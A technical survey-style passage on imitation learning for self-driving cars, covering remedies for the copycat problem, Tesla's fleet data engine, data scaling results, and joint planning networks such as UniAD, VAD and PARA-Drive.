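Their remedy divides the policy into an encoder, which turns recent observations into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which chooses an action from that list. During training, a third network, called the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the list, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information needed to choose the current one, because the two are usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the correct current action, so the encoder learns to remove only the information about the previous action that the current action doesn't already reveal. The method also adds noise to the list to limit how much information it carries, as comma.ai later did for a different false cue.

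The remedy raised the two-legged robot's score from 592 to 1,296 (the expert scored 2,428) and the one-legged robot's from 293 to 1,086 (the expert scored 1,780). The adversary alone more than doubled the one-legged robot's score, even though the policy's prediction error on recorded demonstrations was about ten times as large. These robots received joint measurements as input. With images as input, the researchers saw no significant improvement, and in their later tests on simulated driving the method performed about as well as ordinary cloning.

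The 2021 study by Wen and colleagues left the network alone and changed the weight of the training examples:

1. A small network learns to predict each action from earlier actions alone, with no view of the road.
2. The frames on which it does worst are the ones where the demonstrator reacted to something, such as a light turning green.
3. The driving network trains on all the frames, but errors on these "keyframes" count for more.

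This raises ε in the condition above, so copying is penalized more. In dense NoCrash traffic, the weighting increased the share of completed routes from 33% to 43%. However, a network that saw only the latest image and the car's speed also completed 43%. The history helped only when the researchers withheld the speed. The single-image network then completed 9% of routes, ordinary cloning from several images 26%, and the keyframe method 37%. In the standard test, then, the history was useful mainly as a source of the car's speed. With too much weight on keyframes, the car sometimes failed even to follow its lane.

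Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, gave the network an easier shortcut than copying the previous action. A first network makes a rough estimate of the right action from the latest image alone. A second network uses this estimate and all seven images to make the final decision. The estimate can't be a copy of the previous action, because a single image with no speed reading doesn't reveal it. The method, called PrimeNet, relies on the fact that neural networks tend to find simple solutions first. In a small demonstration, the researchers generated data from a formula containing *x*⁵ and showed the network only values of *x* between 0 and 1, where a formula with *x*⁴ fits nearly as well. Beyond 1, the network followed the wrong formula when given *x*⁴ as an extra input and the right one when given *x*⁵.

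They trained each method three times without a speed input and compared the methods in dense NoCrash traffic. The last column is the number of collisions, calculated by subtracting the other two columns from the 100 routes, because every route ends in completion, a timeout or a collision.

| Method | Routes completed | Ran out of time | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven images, ordinary cloning | 34.1 | 36.1 | 29.8 |
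| Latest image only | 13.1 | 11.1 | 75.8 |
| Past images randomly erased | 35.6 | 20.3 | 44.1 |
| Adversary | 31.2 | 35.3 | 33.5 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 24.8 | 33.3 |
| PrimeNet | 49.3 | 12.0 | 38.7 |
| DAgger | 42.7 | 23.0 | 34.3 |

PrimeNet had the highest completion rate, beating even DAgger, which used an expert's corrections. It still failed on more than half the routes. Most of its gain came from cars getting stuck far less often. Its cars also had more collisions than cars trained by ordinary cloning, presumably in part because a car that keeps moving has more chances to hit something.

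### Better scores or the right causes

A higher completion rate doesn't show that a network brakes because of a pedestrian. Wen and colleagues also map where their networks respond in the image. PrimeNet responds to a red light and a pedestrian, while the ordinary clone responds little to either. As with PilotNet, though, a network's response to an object may not control the car.

A better test is to change the scene and watch how the network drives. Bansal and colleagues ran ChauffeurNet through 20 situations with and without the stop sign, and another 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly every time, which is good evidence that it had learned those two causes. The test was easier to pass than it would be for a network driving from camera images, because ChauffeurNet's input was a simplified drawing that engineers had already limited to the things that matter to a driver.

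For networks that work from images, *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports an intervention test that measures how often a policy repeats its last action and ignores the current scene. Policies trained by ordinary cloning from several images did this in nearly half the cases. Keyframe weighting lowered the rate, and the paper's own method, which centers on predicting the change in action, lowered it to 16%. The method does reduce copying, but a car that ignores the scene in about one in six such cases is still unsafe.

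All these remedies also depend on people knowing the false cue in advance. Wen and colleagues could remove, outweigh or bypass the previous action because they knew it was the problem. Their methods would not correct a network that steers by a ditch or by the fencing around a demonstration course. De Haan and colleagues' search over possible causes is more general, but it needs trial runs or an expert. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both by varying only the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a true cause from the policy. They applied it to balancing a pole on a cart and moving a simulated arm. Their method too requires the world to be described as separate features.

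## Collecting rare situations from customer fleets, from 2016

Remedies for causal confusion change how a network learns from existing recordings. A company whose customers drive its cars every day can also choose which situations to record next. Tesla introduced the hardware for this in October 2016, when it went from one camera per car to eight, according to TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese history of the company's driver-assistance program. Tesla also spent about six months developing its own image-recognition software to replace that of its supplier Mobileye, which Tesla's engineers could neither inspect nor change.

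### Why ordinary miles stop helping

Most driving is repetitive. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings from more than ten countries. The car was keeping its lane in 91.8% of the data, turning in 5.2% and changing lanes in 3%. The recordings cover a little over 400,000 kilometers (250,000 miles), so an event that happens once per million miles probably doesn't occur in them.

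Suppose a company wants 1,000 examples of an event that occurs about once per million miles. A thousand test cars that each drive 200 miles a day cover 200,000 miles a day and encounter the event about once every five days, so they need almost 14 years. A million customer cars that each drive 30 miles a day cover 30 million miles a day and encounter it about 30 times a day, so they need about 33 days.

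At an average of 30 miles per hour, the customer cars' daily driving fills 360 million ten-second clips, only 30 of which contain the event. Software in the car therefore has to select which clips to upload. Even if it wrongly selected only one clip in 100,000, the fleet would upload 3,600 useless clips a day along with the 30 useful ones.

### Tesla's data engine

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, called the company's solution a data engine. He described it to investors in April 2019 and to computer-vision researchers in June 2021. The cycle runs as follows:

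1. Engineers write a trigger, a test that runs on customers' cars and fires when a certain situation occurs. A post on the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club gives the example of a cut-in, in which another car moves into the Tesla's lane on a highway.
2. When the trigger fires, the car uploads a clip of about ten seconds. In the forum's example, the fleet returns some 10,000 clips within a few days.
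3. Software labels the clips with hindsight. The later frames show that the other car did cut in, so they supply the correct answer for the earlier frames, when it was only beginning to drift.
4. Engineers retrain the network on these examples. It can learn which early signs come before a cut-in, such as a turn signal or a slight change in the other car's angle, without anyone listing them.
5. Tesla sends the new network to customers' cars in shadow mode, in which it runs without controlling anything. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the comparison is with the older network, the radar and the driver's behavior.
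6. Engineers use the disagreements to refine the triggers and start again. When the network is good enough, they release it.

CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports Elon Musk saying that the network watches and learns whether or not the driver-assistance system is on. But the car only runs the network and uploads clips, and Tesla trains the network in its data centers.

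Karpathy's best-known example is a stop sign partly hidden by leaves. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, engineers noticed the problem partly because the network's boxes around such signs flickered. They trained a rough detector on the few examples they had and sent it to the fleet, which returned tens of thousands of similar images. The detector could be too unreliable to drive by, because it only had to find enough examples of the rare case to train the better network.

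By 2021, Tesla was using the same cycle to build a dataset for measuring the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that covered Karpathy's talk, reports the company's figures as 221 hand-written triggers and a final dataset of a million ten-second videos with six billion labeled objects, or 1.5 petabytes. Some triggers fired when the camera and the radar disagreed, and others at the entrance to a tunnel or behind a car with something on its roof. The labels came from human annotators, radar readings and neural networks too slow to run in a car. According to TechTalks, the triggers took four months to develop, and the team went through the cycle seven times.

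These are Tesla's own claims. The dataset was also fairly small, since a million ten-second videos come to about 2,800 hours, a third of what Naumann and colleagues used. If it was unusually valuable, that was because of the clips Tesla chose.

In shadow mode, the silent network never moves the car, so this is an open-loop test on public roads. It can expose a bad decision in a situation that the human driver reached, but it can't show where the network's own small errors would have taken the car. Triggers are limited because someone must think of each situation first. Dynamically Typed jokingly proposed a 222nd trigger, for a moving truck with switched-off traffic lights on the back.

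Tesla has more recently described a much larger flow of data. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, said in October 2025 that the fleet produced the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, as Teslarati reported. That is about 4.4 million hours, or an hour a day from 4.4 million cars. The figure is a company claim about how much customers drive, and software selects a small part of that driving for training. At a conference in June 2026, Elluswamy said that 1.3 million cars had supervised self-driving and that more than 10.8 billion miles had been driven with it, according to a Chinese account of the talk, 天天值得买's *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026).

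Elluswamy argues that the network needs so much fleet data because its input is so large. Seven cameras recording 36 frames per second over the last 30 seconds, together with maps, sound and motion readings, give it about two billion tokens, or small pieces of data. From these it outputs only two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. It has to learn which few of the inputs should determine those two outputs.

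Collecting data from a fleet works well against some kinds of causal confusion. One of Pomerleau's networks relied on a ditch to steer because the ditch was always on the right in its training data, whereas a fleet's recordings include ditches on both sides. Fleet data helps less with the copycat problem, because drivers everywhere mostly continue what they were just doing.

### Other sources of demonstrations

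Waymo doesn't sell cars, and for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues used only recordings of its own safety drivers. They left out every mile that the software had driven, even in part. They sampled nearly six million drives, removed duplicates and kept a varied selection totaling 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. A random sample of the same mileage would contain five or six events of a kind that happens once per million miles.

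Waymo can also collect demonstrations without customers, because its cars record the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around them. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks to predict the paths of eight surrounding road users, but not the Waymo car's own path, then tested how well the networks predicted the Waymo car. By comparing the miles needed to reach the same accuracy, they estimated that ten observed miles were as useful as two or three miles of demonstration by a safety driver. The estimate may be too high, because Waymo cars recorded all the data, so the observed drivers were on the same streets at the same times as the Waymo drivers.

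Other companies fall between the two. comma.ai, like Tesla, collects drives from the people who use its software. The British company Wayve seems to have had similar ambitions. In 2021 its head, Alex Kendall, gave a talk, *AV2.0*, whose title mentions deploying end-to-end networks "at fleet scale". A Wayve study that Baniodeh and colleagues discuss used 4,700 hours of recordings to train a model that generates driving videos.

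University researchers have far less driving data. Naumann and colleagues list four widely used public datasets: nuScenes has 15 hours of driving, Waymo's motion dataset has 574, Lyft's has 1,001 and nuPlan has 1,282. Some newer datasets are deliberately small. The survey by Xu and colleagues puts a 2025 Waymo dataset of 4,021 clips among those that emphasize the value of each scene. Another dataset from the same year has 310,895 clips from around the world.

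### Choosing what to copy

Takeovers can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. The seconds before a takeover may show the system making a mistake, and the seconds after it may show a person recovering from that mistake. This is close to what DAgger asks an expert to provide, and customers provide it unprompted. However, drivers also take over to stop for coffee or because the system is too slow. Somebody has to filter out these cases before training, or the system will learn from them as if they corrected errors. Disagreement between a silent network and the driver has the same problem, since sometimes the driver is wrong.

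Engineers can use one good example to find more. A network converts each clip into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar lists, and software returns the clips whose lists are closest to the example's. Networks trained on captioned pictures can convert text in the same way, so an engineer can also search for a phrase such as "mattress on the road". The same comparison helps remove near-duplicates, as Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*.

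Xu and colleagues combine several of these ideas into a score for each scene *s*:

$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s)$$

Here *R* is how dangerous the scene is, *U* is how uncertain the current network is about it, and *D* is how different it is from the existing training data. The weights *w* set the importance of each. The score changes as the network improves, because *U* falls for scenes the network has mastered.

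For example, suppose a close cut-in on a wet highway has values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for danger, uncertainty and novelty, and a carnival float on an empty street has 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cut-in scores higher, at 0.59 to the float's 0.50. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the float scores higher, at 0.74 to the cut-in's 0.44. The drives don't determine the weights, so someone has to choose them.

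A bad driver's clips are as useful as a good driver's for teaching a network to detect objects, but when the network learns to drive, the driver's actions are the labels. Waymo has a simple rule of using only safety drivers, while a company that learns from customers has to decide which of them drive well. If it discards every clip in which the driver exceeds the speed limit, the car may obstruct traffic on a highway where everyone speeds. If it keeps them, the car learns to speed. The same choice arises with drivers who roll through stop signs on empty streets.

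Elluswamy has argued that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". His example is a puddle that a driver can either drive through or avoid by briefly crossing the center line. The right choice depends on the size of the puddle, the road surface and the oncoming traffic, and he is right that this would be hard to write as rules. But people differ on it, and the network will learn the habits of the drivers who remain after filtering. The designers of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed had to put a number on each risk. Engineers who filter demonstrations make some of the same decisions, but theirs are harder for outsiders to check because nobody publishes the clips they left out.

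### More hours or a better mix

Several groups have measured how driving networks improve with more data. Naumann and colleagues, who included two of PilotNet's developers, trained the same network on 16 hours of driving, then 32, and so on up to 8,192. It received one front-camera image, the car's current motion and the next maneuver, and planned three seconds ahead. They left out past images, as DAVE's engineers had. On roads in areas missing from the training data, the final displacement error followed the curve

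$$\text{error}(x) = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

where *x* is the number of hours and an error of 1 is the result after 16 hours. At 8,192 hours, the curve gives 0.58. Unlimited driving of the same kind would bring it down only to 0.543, a further improvement of less than 7%.

The researchers estimated that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. The true figures may be higher, since curves fitted to the smaller datasets had mostly underestimated how much data the next gains needed. By Elluswamy's figure, Tesla's customers drive 273,000 hours in about an hour and a half, so a large fleet could easily supply the data, but the data would improve performance only slightly, at least for this network. A larger network matched its best result with only about 3,000 hours, so the network's size accounted for part of the limit.

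In closed loop, the gains ended at a much smaller amount of data. The group let the networks drive on two simulated highways with little traffic and measured the distance until the car left the road. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then leveled off at about one kilometer. Altering the training images to look more like the simulator's did not help, and neither did enlarging the planning part of the network. Naumann and colleagues partly blame covariate shift and suggest adding examples of recovery, as PilotNet's engineers had done with shifted images.

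Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that closed-loop driving kept improving as they used more computing for training. They trained 84 networks with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters to predict the movements of eight road users over 11 seconds. The networks received lanes, traffic lights and the positions of road users from Waymo's perception software, not camera images. When computing increased tenfold, the best results came from making the network about four times as large and using nearly three times as many examples. The best networks were about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same amount of computing, which suggests that driving needs more data relative to network size than language does.

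To test the driving, the engineers briefly trained each network further to follow a route, then ran it in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users replayed recorded movements, and networks trained by imitation controlled the rest so that they could react. At every step, the network generated 128 possible paths, and software chose one close to the average of the others, with a bonus for progress. The engineers tuned this bonus for each network so that all drove about equally assertively. A run failed if the car collided or traveled much more or less distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as computing increased, though the decline slowed toward a limit.

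Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no link between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared networks of different designs. That can't explain the NVIDIA result, which came from a fixed design trained on increasing amounts of data. The results more plausibly differ because Waymo's networks received a cleaned-up description of the scene and had help from the path-selection software. Waymo also increased data, network size and computing together, so its result doesn't show what more miles alone would do. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study in the GPUDrive simulator, networks trained by behavioral cloning collided and left the road less as their data grew, but the improvement leveled off after about 20,000 scenes.

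Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), who worked partly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, looked at both the amount of data and its mix. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* uses four million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours, divided into 23 types of situation. The system took in camera images and lidar, and the researchers trained it on sets ranging from 10,000 demonstrations to the full four million. On 1,300 recorded test drives, the average displacement error was proportional to

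$$X^{-0.188}$$

where *X* is the number of demonstrations. Doubling the data cut the error by about 12%, and halving the error took about 40 times as much data.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the system in closed loop on 100 scenes reconstructed from real drives. Scores for following the route and making progress rose steadily with more data, while those for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly, which they attribute partly to causal confusion. The two sets of tests used different scenes, which may explain part of the difference in results.

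Then they kept the total at two million demonstrations but included more examples of two situations that the system handled badly. One was joining a main highway from a side road. When the number of examples rose from 643 to 2,569, the error in that situation fell by about a quarter, from 0.786 to 0.593. If the error there followed the overall curve, the same improvement would take about seven million more demonstrations of all kinds, instead of fewer than 2,000 more of that situation. This is the best available evidence for the reasoning behind Tesla's triggers, though the researchers measured only displacement error on recorded drives.

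Adding more of whatever the system does worst isn't necessarily the best use of a limited budget, because some situations improve quickly with a little data and others slowly with a lot. Dimlioglu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, estimate this for each group of clips by running small training experiments and fitting the curve

$$\Delta U(n) = a\,(1 - e^{-n/\tau})$$

where Δ*U* is the gain in the driving score from *n* added clips, *a* is the largest gain the group can give, and τ sets how quickly the gains run out. Suppose city clips have *a* = 6 and τ = 200, and suburban clips have *a* = 10 and τ = 1,000. The first city clip adds about 0.03 points and the first suburban clip 0.01. The method therefore takes about 220 city clips before it takes any suburban ones, even though the suburbs have more to give in the long run.

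With clips grouped by city, the method matched the score of training on all the data while using 42% less of it. The score, calculated on recorded drives, combines nine measures, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The larger pool contained only about 90 hours, so the same curves may not hold for a fleet. Adding poor data can even do harm. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) reports that adding every available computer-generated scene often makes a system worse.

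A system can learn to handle some rare situations without examples of them. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of situation from training, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. After 50,000 demonstrations, the system's error was clearly larger in that situation than in similar ones it had trained on. After two million, it was smaller. The training data included fast driving and, separately, steering around obstacles at low speed, and with enough of both the system could combine them.

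## Joint networks for perception, prediction and planning, from 2022

The studies of fleet data varied the training data and mostly kept the network's task the same, while another line of research gave the network more to learn from each recording. PilotNet learned only a path. ChauffeurNet's planner received lanes and road users from separate perception software, which stayed fixed while the planner trained. In the designs that spread from 2022, a single network handles both perception and planning. It learns to detect vehicles and lanes, predict movements and reproduce the driver's path, and a person can inspect its detections and predictions. Xu and colleagues call such systems modular end-to-end.

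The best-known example is UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving), which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. The paper won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. TransFuser had already learned to map lanes and locate cars as side tasks. But tasks that share a network can interfere with each other, so Hu and colleagues chose and arranged UniAD's tasks according to whether they helped the planner.

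### From camera images to a plan

UniAD works in six steps:

1. An existing module, BEVFormer, converts the images from six cameras into a grid seen from above. The grid has 200 × 200 cells, each about half a meter wide, and reaches 51 meters in every direction. Each cell holds 256 numbers that describe what the cameras saw there.
2. A tracking module finds other road users with the help of queries. A query is a list of 256 numbers that stands for one object and gathers information about it from the grid by attention. Once a query has found a car, it stays with that car in later images. The network drops it only after two seconds without a confident match, so a car that passes behind a truck isn't lost. One extra query stands for the ego vehicle.
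3. A mapping module uses 300 more queries to find lanes, dividers and pedestrian crossings.
4. A motion module combines the object and map queries and predicts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds.
5. An occupancy module predicts which grid cells other road users will cover during the next two seconds.
6. The planner combines the ego vehicle's query with a command (turn left, turn right or keep forward), consults the grid again and outputs six waypoints for the next three seconds.

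In a conventional pipeline, perception passes on a box for each object it detects and nothing for those it misses. A query carries much more information than a box does, and because the planner also takes the grid as input, it can use information about objects that the tracker missed. Hu and colleagues show an example in which the tracking module at first failed to detect a car approaching an intersection at high speed, but the planner's attention was still strong at the car's position.

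### Training toward the plan

UniAD's training loss has one term for each task:

$$L = L_{\text{track}} + L_{\text{map}} + L_{\text{motion}} + L_{\text{occ}} + L_{\text{plan}}$$

The first four terms compare the network's boxes, lanes, predicted paths and occupied cells with labels. The last one combines imitation with a penalty for collisions:

$$L_{\text{plan}} = \lVert \hat{\tau} - \tilde{\tau} \rVert_2 + 2.5 \sum_{(\omega,\delta)} \omega\, L_{\text{col}}(\hat{\tau}, \delta)$$

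Here τ̂ is the planned trajectory and τ̃ the human driver's. *L*<sub>col</sub> measures how much the car's outline, enlarged by a margin δ, overlaps other road users along the plan. The weight ω is 1 for the car's true size, 0.4 for a margin of 0.5 and 0.1 for a margin of 1. If the overlaps at these three sizes are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the penalty is 2.5 × (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.02), or 0.45. ChauffeurNet used a similar penalty.

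The network is trained in two stages, learning only tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then all five tasks for 20 more. Hu and colleagues found this more stable than training everything at once. To save memory, they kept the image-processing layers fixed in both stages and the layers that build the grid fixed in the second. Errors in the plan therefore never changed how the network turns pictures into a grid.

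The planner's output isn't the final trajectory either. When the system runs, a separate calculation shifts the plan away from the cells that the occupancy module expects other road users to cover:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau}\ \lVert \tau - \hat{\tau} \rVert_2 + 5 \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat{O}^t)$$

The first part keeps the new trajectory τ close to the planned one. The function *D* adds a penalty for each cell near a waypoint that the prediction Ô marks as occupied, and the penalty falls with distance along a bell curve. With the factor of 5, an occupied cell at the waypoint adds 2.0, one a unit away adds 1.2, and one three units away adds 0.02. The calculation doesn't use the demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues chose its weights.

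### Which intermediate tasks helped

Hu and colleagues trained versions of UniAD with different sets of tasks on nuScenes, a public dataset of short driving clips. They measured displacement error and the share of plans that would have put the car where the recording shows another road user.

| Tasks in the network | Average displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
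| Tracking, mapping, motion and planning | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five tasks | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All five tasks, with separate outputs | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

Tracking, mapping and motion forecasting together cut the displacement error by 10% and collisions by 7%. Adding occupancy prediction left the displacement error almost unchanged but cut collisions by 40%. Tracking and mapping also helped indirectly, by making the error in predicting other road users' paths 9.7% lower.

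The last row shows that the extra labels did not help by themselves. When the five tasks shared the grid but exchanged no information, the plans were worse than those of the network trained only to plan.

The benefit of occupancy prediction is hard to interpret because the calculation that adjusts the final plan depends on it. In a separate experiment, that calculation alone cut the collision rate from 0.30% to 0.13% one second ahead and from 1.39% to 1.05% three seconds ahead. It also moved the plan away from the human's path, raising the displacement error at one second from 0.44 to 0.54 meters. Much of the apparent improvement in learning therefore probably comes from this hand-written safety correction. Hu and colleagues also did not test planning with occupancy but without motion forecasting, so the table doesn't show what occupancy would contribute alone.

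The planning-only network may also have benefited from perception labels. UniAD starts from BEVFormer layers already trained to detect objects, and if the planning-only version did too, the table understates the value of those labels.

When Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of image-processing network, more accurate perception improved the plan surprisingly little. From the smallest network to the largest, the tracking score rose from 0.24 to 0.41, but the displacement error fell only from 1.04 to 1.03 meters and the collision rate from 0.32% to 0.29%. Either the planner didn't need better tracking or the test was too easy to show the benefit. All of these tests were open-loop, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had no closed-loop demonstration.

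### VAD's lines instead of grids

UniAD processed 1.8 frames per second on a data-center processor, too slow for a car in traffic. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed *VAD* (Vectorized Autonomous Driving) to avoid much of this computation. UniAD marks its map and occupancy predictions cell by cell, while VAD describes lane dividers, road edges and crossings as lines made of a few points, and each road user's future as a set of possible paths. VAD still builds a grid of features from the camera images, but it makes no occupancy map and does not correct the finished plan.

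Instead, three rules shape the plan during training. One keeps the car a minimum distance from other road users, with a longer distance ahead and behind than to the sides. Another keeps it away from the road's edge, and the last keeps it pointing along its lane. The rule for the road's edge adds this penalty at each waypoint:

$$L^{t} = \max(0,\ \delta - d^{t})$$

where *d* is the distance to the nearest edge and δ is a threshold. With a threshold of 1 meter, a waypoint 0.4 meters from the edge adds 0.6, and one 1.2 meters away adds nothing. The rule about other road users relies on VAD's own forecasts of where they will go, so a wrong forecast can push the plan in the wrong direction.

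Jiang and colleagues reported that VAD had an average displacement error of 0.72 meters and a collision rate of 0.22%, compared with 1.03 meters and 0.31% for UniAD. VAD ran at 4.5 frames per second. A smaller version reached 16.8, with an error of 0.78 meters but a collision rate of 0.38%, higher than UniAD's. The gain in speed is convincing, but the gain in accuracy is not, because the two papers calculated their averages differently. When Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) scored both systems the same way for *PARA-Drive*, VAD's advantage in displacement error shrank from 0.31 to 0.04 meters, and UniAD had fewer collisions.

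### PARA-Drive and tasks in parallel

UniAD and VAD both partly kept the traditional order of perception, prediction and planning. Weng and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, asked whether a network needs that order. They built a framework in which they could switch tasks on and off, change the connections between them, and choose what information each task passes on.

They found that networks with tasks arranged in sequence, in parallel or in a mixture could all reach the best planning scores of the time. A planner could do so with only the grid and a command as input, if the network also trained on the right other tasks. Some tasks that looked redundant in a sequence were useful in parallel. For example, motion forecasting and occupancy both predict where other road users will be, but a fully parallel network needed both, as well as mapping, to plan well.

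In PARA-Drive, every task uses the same grid and none uses another's output. The tasks influence each other only during training, when all of them shape the grid. After training, engineers can switch off the tasks that the car doesn't need at that moment. Doing so made the network nearly three times as fast. Weng and colleagues reported displacement errors up to 28.8% lower than those of earlier systems, and collision rates up to 43.3% lower.

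This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, whose network with separate outputs planned worse than one that learned planning alone. The two experiments differ in many details, and researchers usually tune a comparison network less than the one they are proposing. Together, the results suggest that intermediate tasks help mainly by teaching the network what to store in the grid, and that passing outputs from one task to the next is one of several ways to use that information. In *DriveTransformer* (2025), Jia, You and colleagues argue more bluntly against a fixed order of tasks, which they say lets errors accumulate and makes training unstable.

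Weng and colleagues also noticed that without the mapping task, plans could run out of the lane or off the road even though displacement error and collision rate stayed about the same. Those two measures can therefore understate the map's contribution.

### Several candidate trajectories

A jointly trained network that outputs a single trajectory can still average the alternatives. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes several ways to avoid this. VADv2, a successor to VAD, divides the possible plans into a large fixed vocabulary and learns the probability of each. GoalFlow picks a goal point, then generates trajectories that lead toward it.

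DiffusionDrive generates candidate trajectories by diffusion, a method best known from image generators. During training, the network is given recorded trajectories with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To plan, it starts from noise and removes it in repeated steps until a plausible trajectory remains. Different starting noise can lead to different trajectories, so at a T-junction one candidate may turn left and another right, with neither shifted toward the wall in between. But each step takes computing time, and a car has to plan many times a second.

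DiffusionDrive shortens the denoising process by starting from a set of typical trajectories, called anchors, instead of pure noise. An anchor that already turns left needs only a few adjustments to fit the road ahead. According to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, this made planning faster and improved the plans.

The car still has to choose one candidate path. The human driver's path is evidence for the candidates near it but gives no information about the others. A left turn the driver didn't take may have been just as good, or it may have led into a cyclist. To judge such candidates, engineers need something besides the demonstration, such as a collision check or a reward.

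Combining joint training with diffusion has continued to improve scores on recorded drives. *UniTeD* (2026) reports that training a diffusion planner jointly with perception, rather than separately, added 2.8 points to PDMS, a score out of 100 that combines measures such as safety and progress. Using diffusion for perception as well added another 0.7.

### What readable outputs cost and what they buy

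In behavioral cloning, the driver labels every moment of the recording by driving. Training a network such as UniAD also requires labels for the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, the location of the lanes, and which boxes in successive frames show the same car. Xu and colleagues note that hand labeling is accurate but too expensive for the amounts of data these systems need. Automatic labeling costs less but introduces noise, misaligned labels and errors that drift over time. They recommend hand labels for rare or dangerous scenes and automatic ones for ordinary driving.

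Because a joint network also outputs the objects it detects, engineers can see some of what went wrong when it fails. Hu and colleagues show one scene in which UniAD misjudges the size of a large trailer that fills the road, and another in which its planner is too cautious about an oncoming vehicle in a dark, narrow street. For the second, they suggest lowering the weight of the collision penalty. A network that outputs only steering doesn't list objects, so engineers can see only which parts of the image it responds to.

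A readable output, such as boxes or a map, shows what the network can extract from the images, but not necessarily what the planner used. UniAD's planner responded to a car that the tracker had missed, which is good for safety but means that the list of tracked cars did not fully explain the plan. The connection is looser still in PARA-Drive, because the planner never receives the boxes or the map. If the map is right and the car leaves its lane, engineers learn that the grid contained the lanes but the planner did not follow them.

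Intermediate outputs don't prevent causal confusion either. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CausalVAD* that these outputs create new ways for it to arise. If other cars in the recordings mostly brake at intersections, a planner that receives both their movements and the map may learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one, and to react late to a braking car elsewhere.

Their remedy borrows a formula from statistics:

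$$P(Y \mid do(S=s)) = \sum_{z} P(Y \mid S=s, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Here *S* is what the network represents about the scene, *Y* is its decision, and *Z* is the background context. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, not by how often it occurs with *S*. Suppose drivers brake behind a braking car 90% of the time at intersections and 70% elsewhere. If 80% of the examples with a braking car come from intersections, the braking rate in the raw data is 86%. If intersections make up only 20% of all driving, the formula gives 74%.

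Nobody has a list of all the contexts that matter, so Tang and colleagues group the internal features of a trained VAD network into clusters and treat each cluster as a context. Added modules then estimate what the context alone would predict and remove that contribution. They report safer plans and better resistance to noise and biased data. The approach depends on whether the clusters capture the misleading contexts, and the clusters come from a network trained on the same biased recordings.

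### Trajectories written as text

Some developers turned to vision-language models for knowledge that driving datasets lack. These models are trained on very large collections of images and text, mostly unrelated to driving, and can answer questions about an image. They may recognize things that a developer's fleet has never recorded, such as a carnival float or an overturned truck.

Waymo's EMMA, presented in October 2024, uses such a model to drive. Apart from the camera images, all of its inputs are text, including the route command and the car's recent motion, and so are its outputs. The planned trajectory is a list of coordinates, so a waypoint 4.20 meters ahead and 0.05 meters to the side appears as those digits. With a different prompt, the same model lists the objects around the car or describes the layout of the road, information that UniAD produces as intermediate outputs.

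A language model generates text piece by piece from a probability distribution, so it can choose the left turn or the right one without averaging them. Numbers fit this format less well because training on text normally treats each symbol as right or wrong. If a model writes digit by digit and the correct value is 4.20 meters, 4.19 has two wrong digits but is off by a centimeter, while 9.20 has one wrong digit and is off by five meters.

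Later systems often reason in language but output the path in another format. In AutoVLA, the language model first writes its reasoning, then picks from a fixed set of short movements that it treats like words. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, the first of which appeared in 2025, a vision-language model writes one sentence giving a decision and its cause, such as nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. A diffusion network then generates the trajectory, using the language model's internal features as input. Alpamayo-R1 learned from examples only, while Alpamayo-1.5 also received reinforcement learning.

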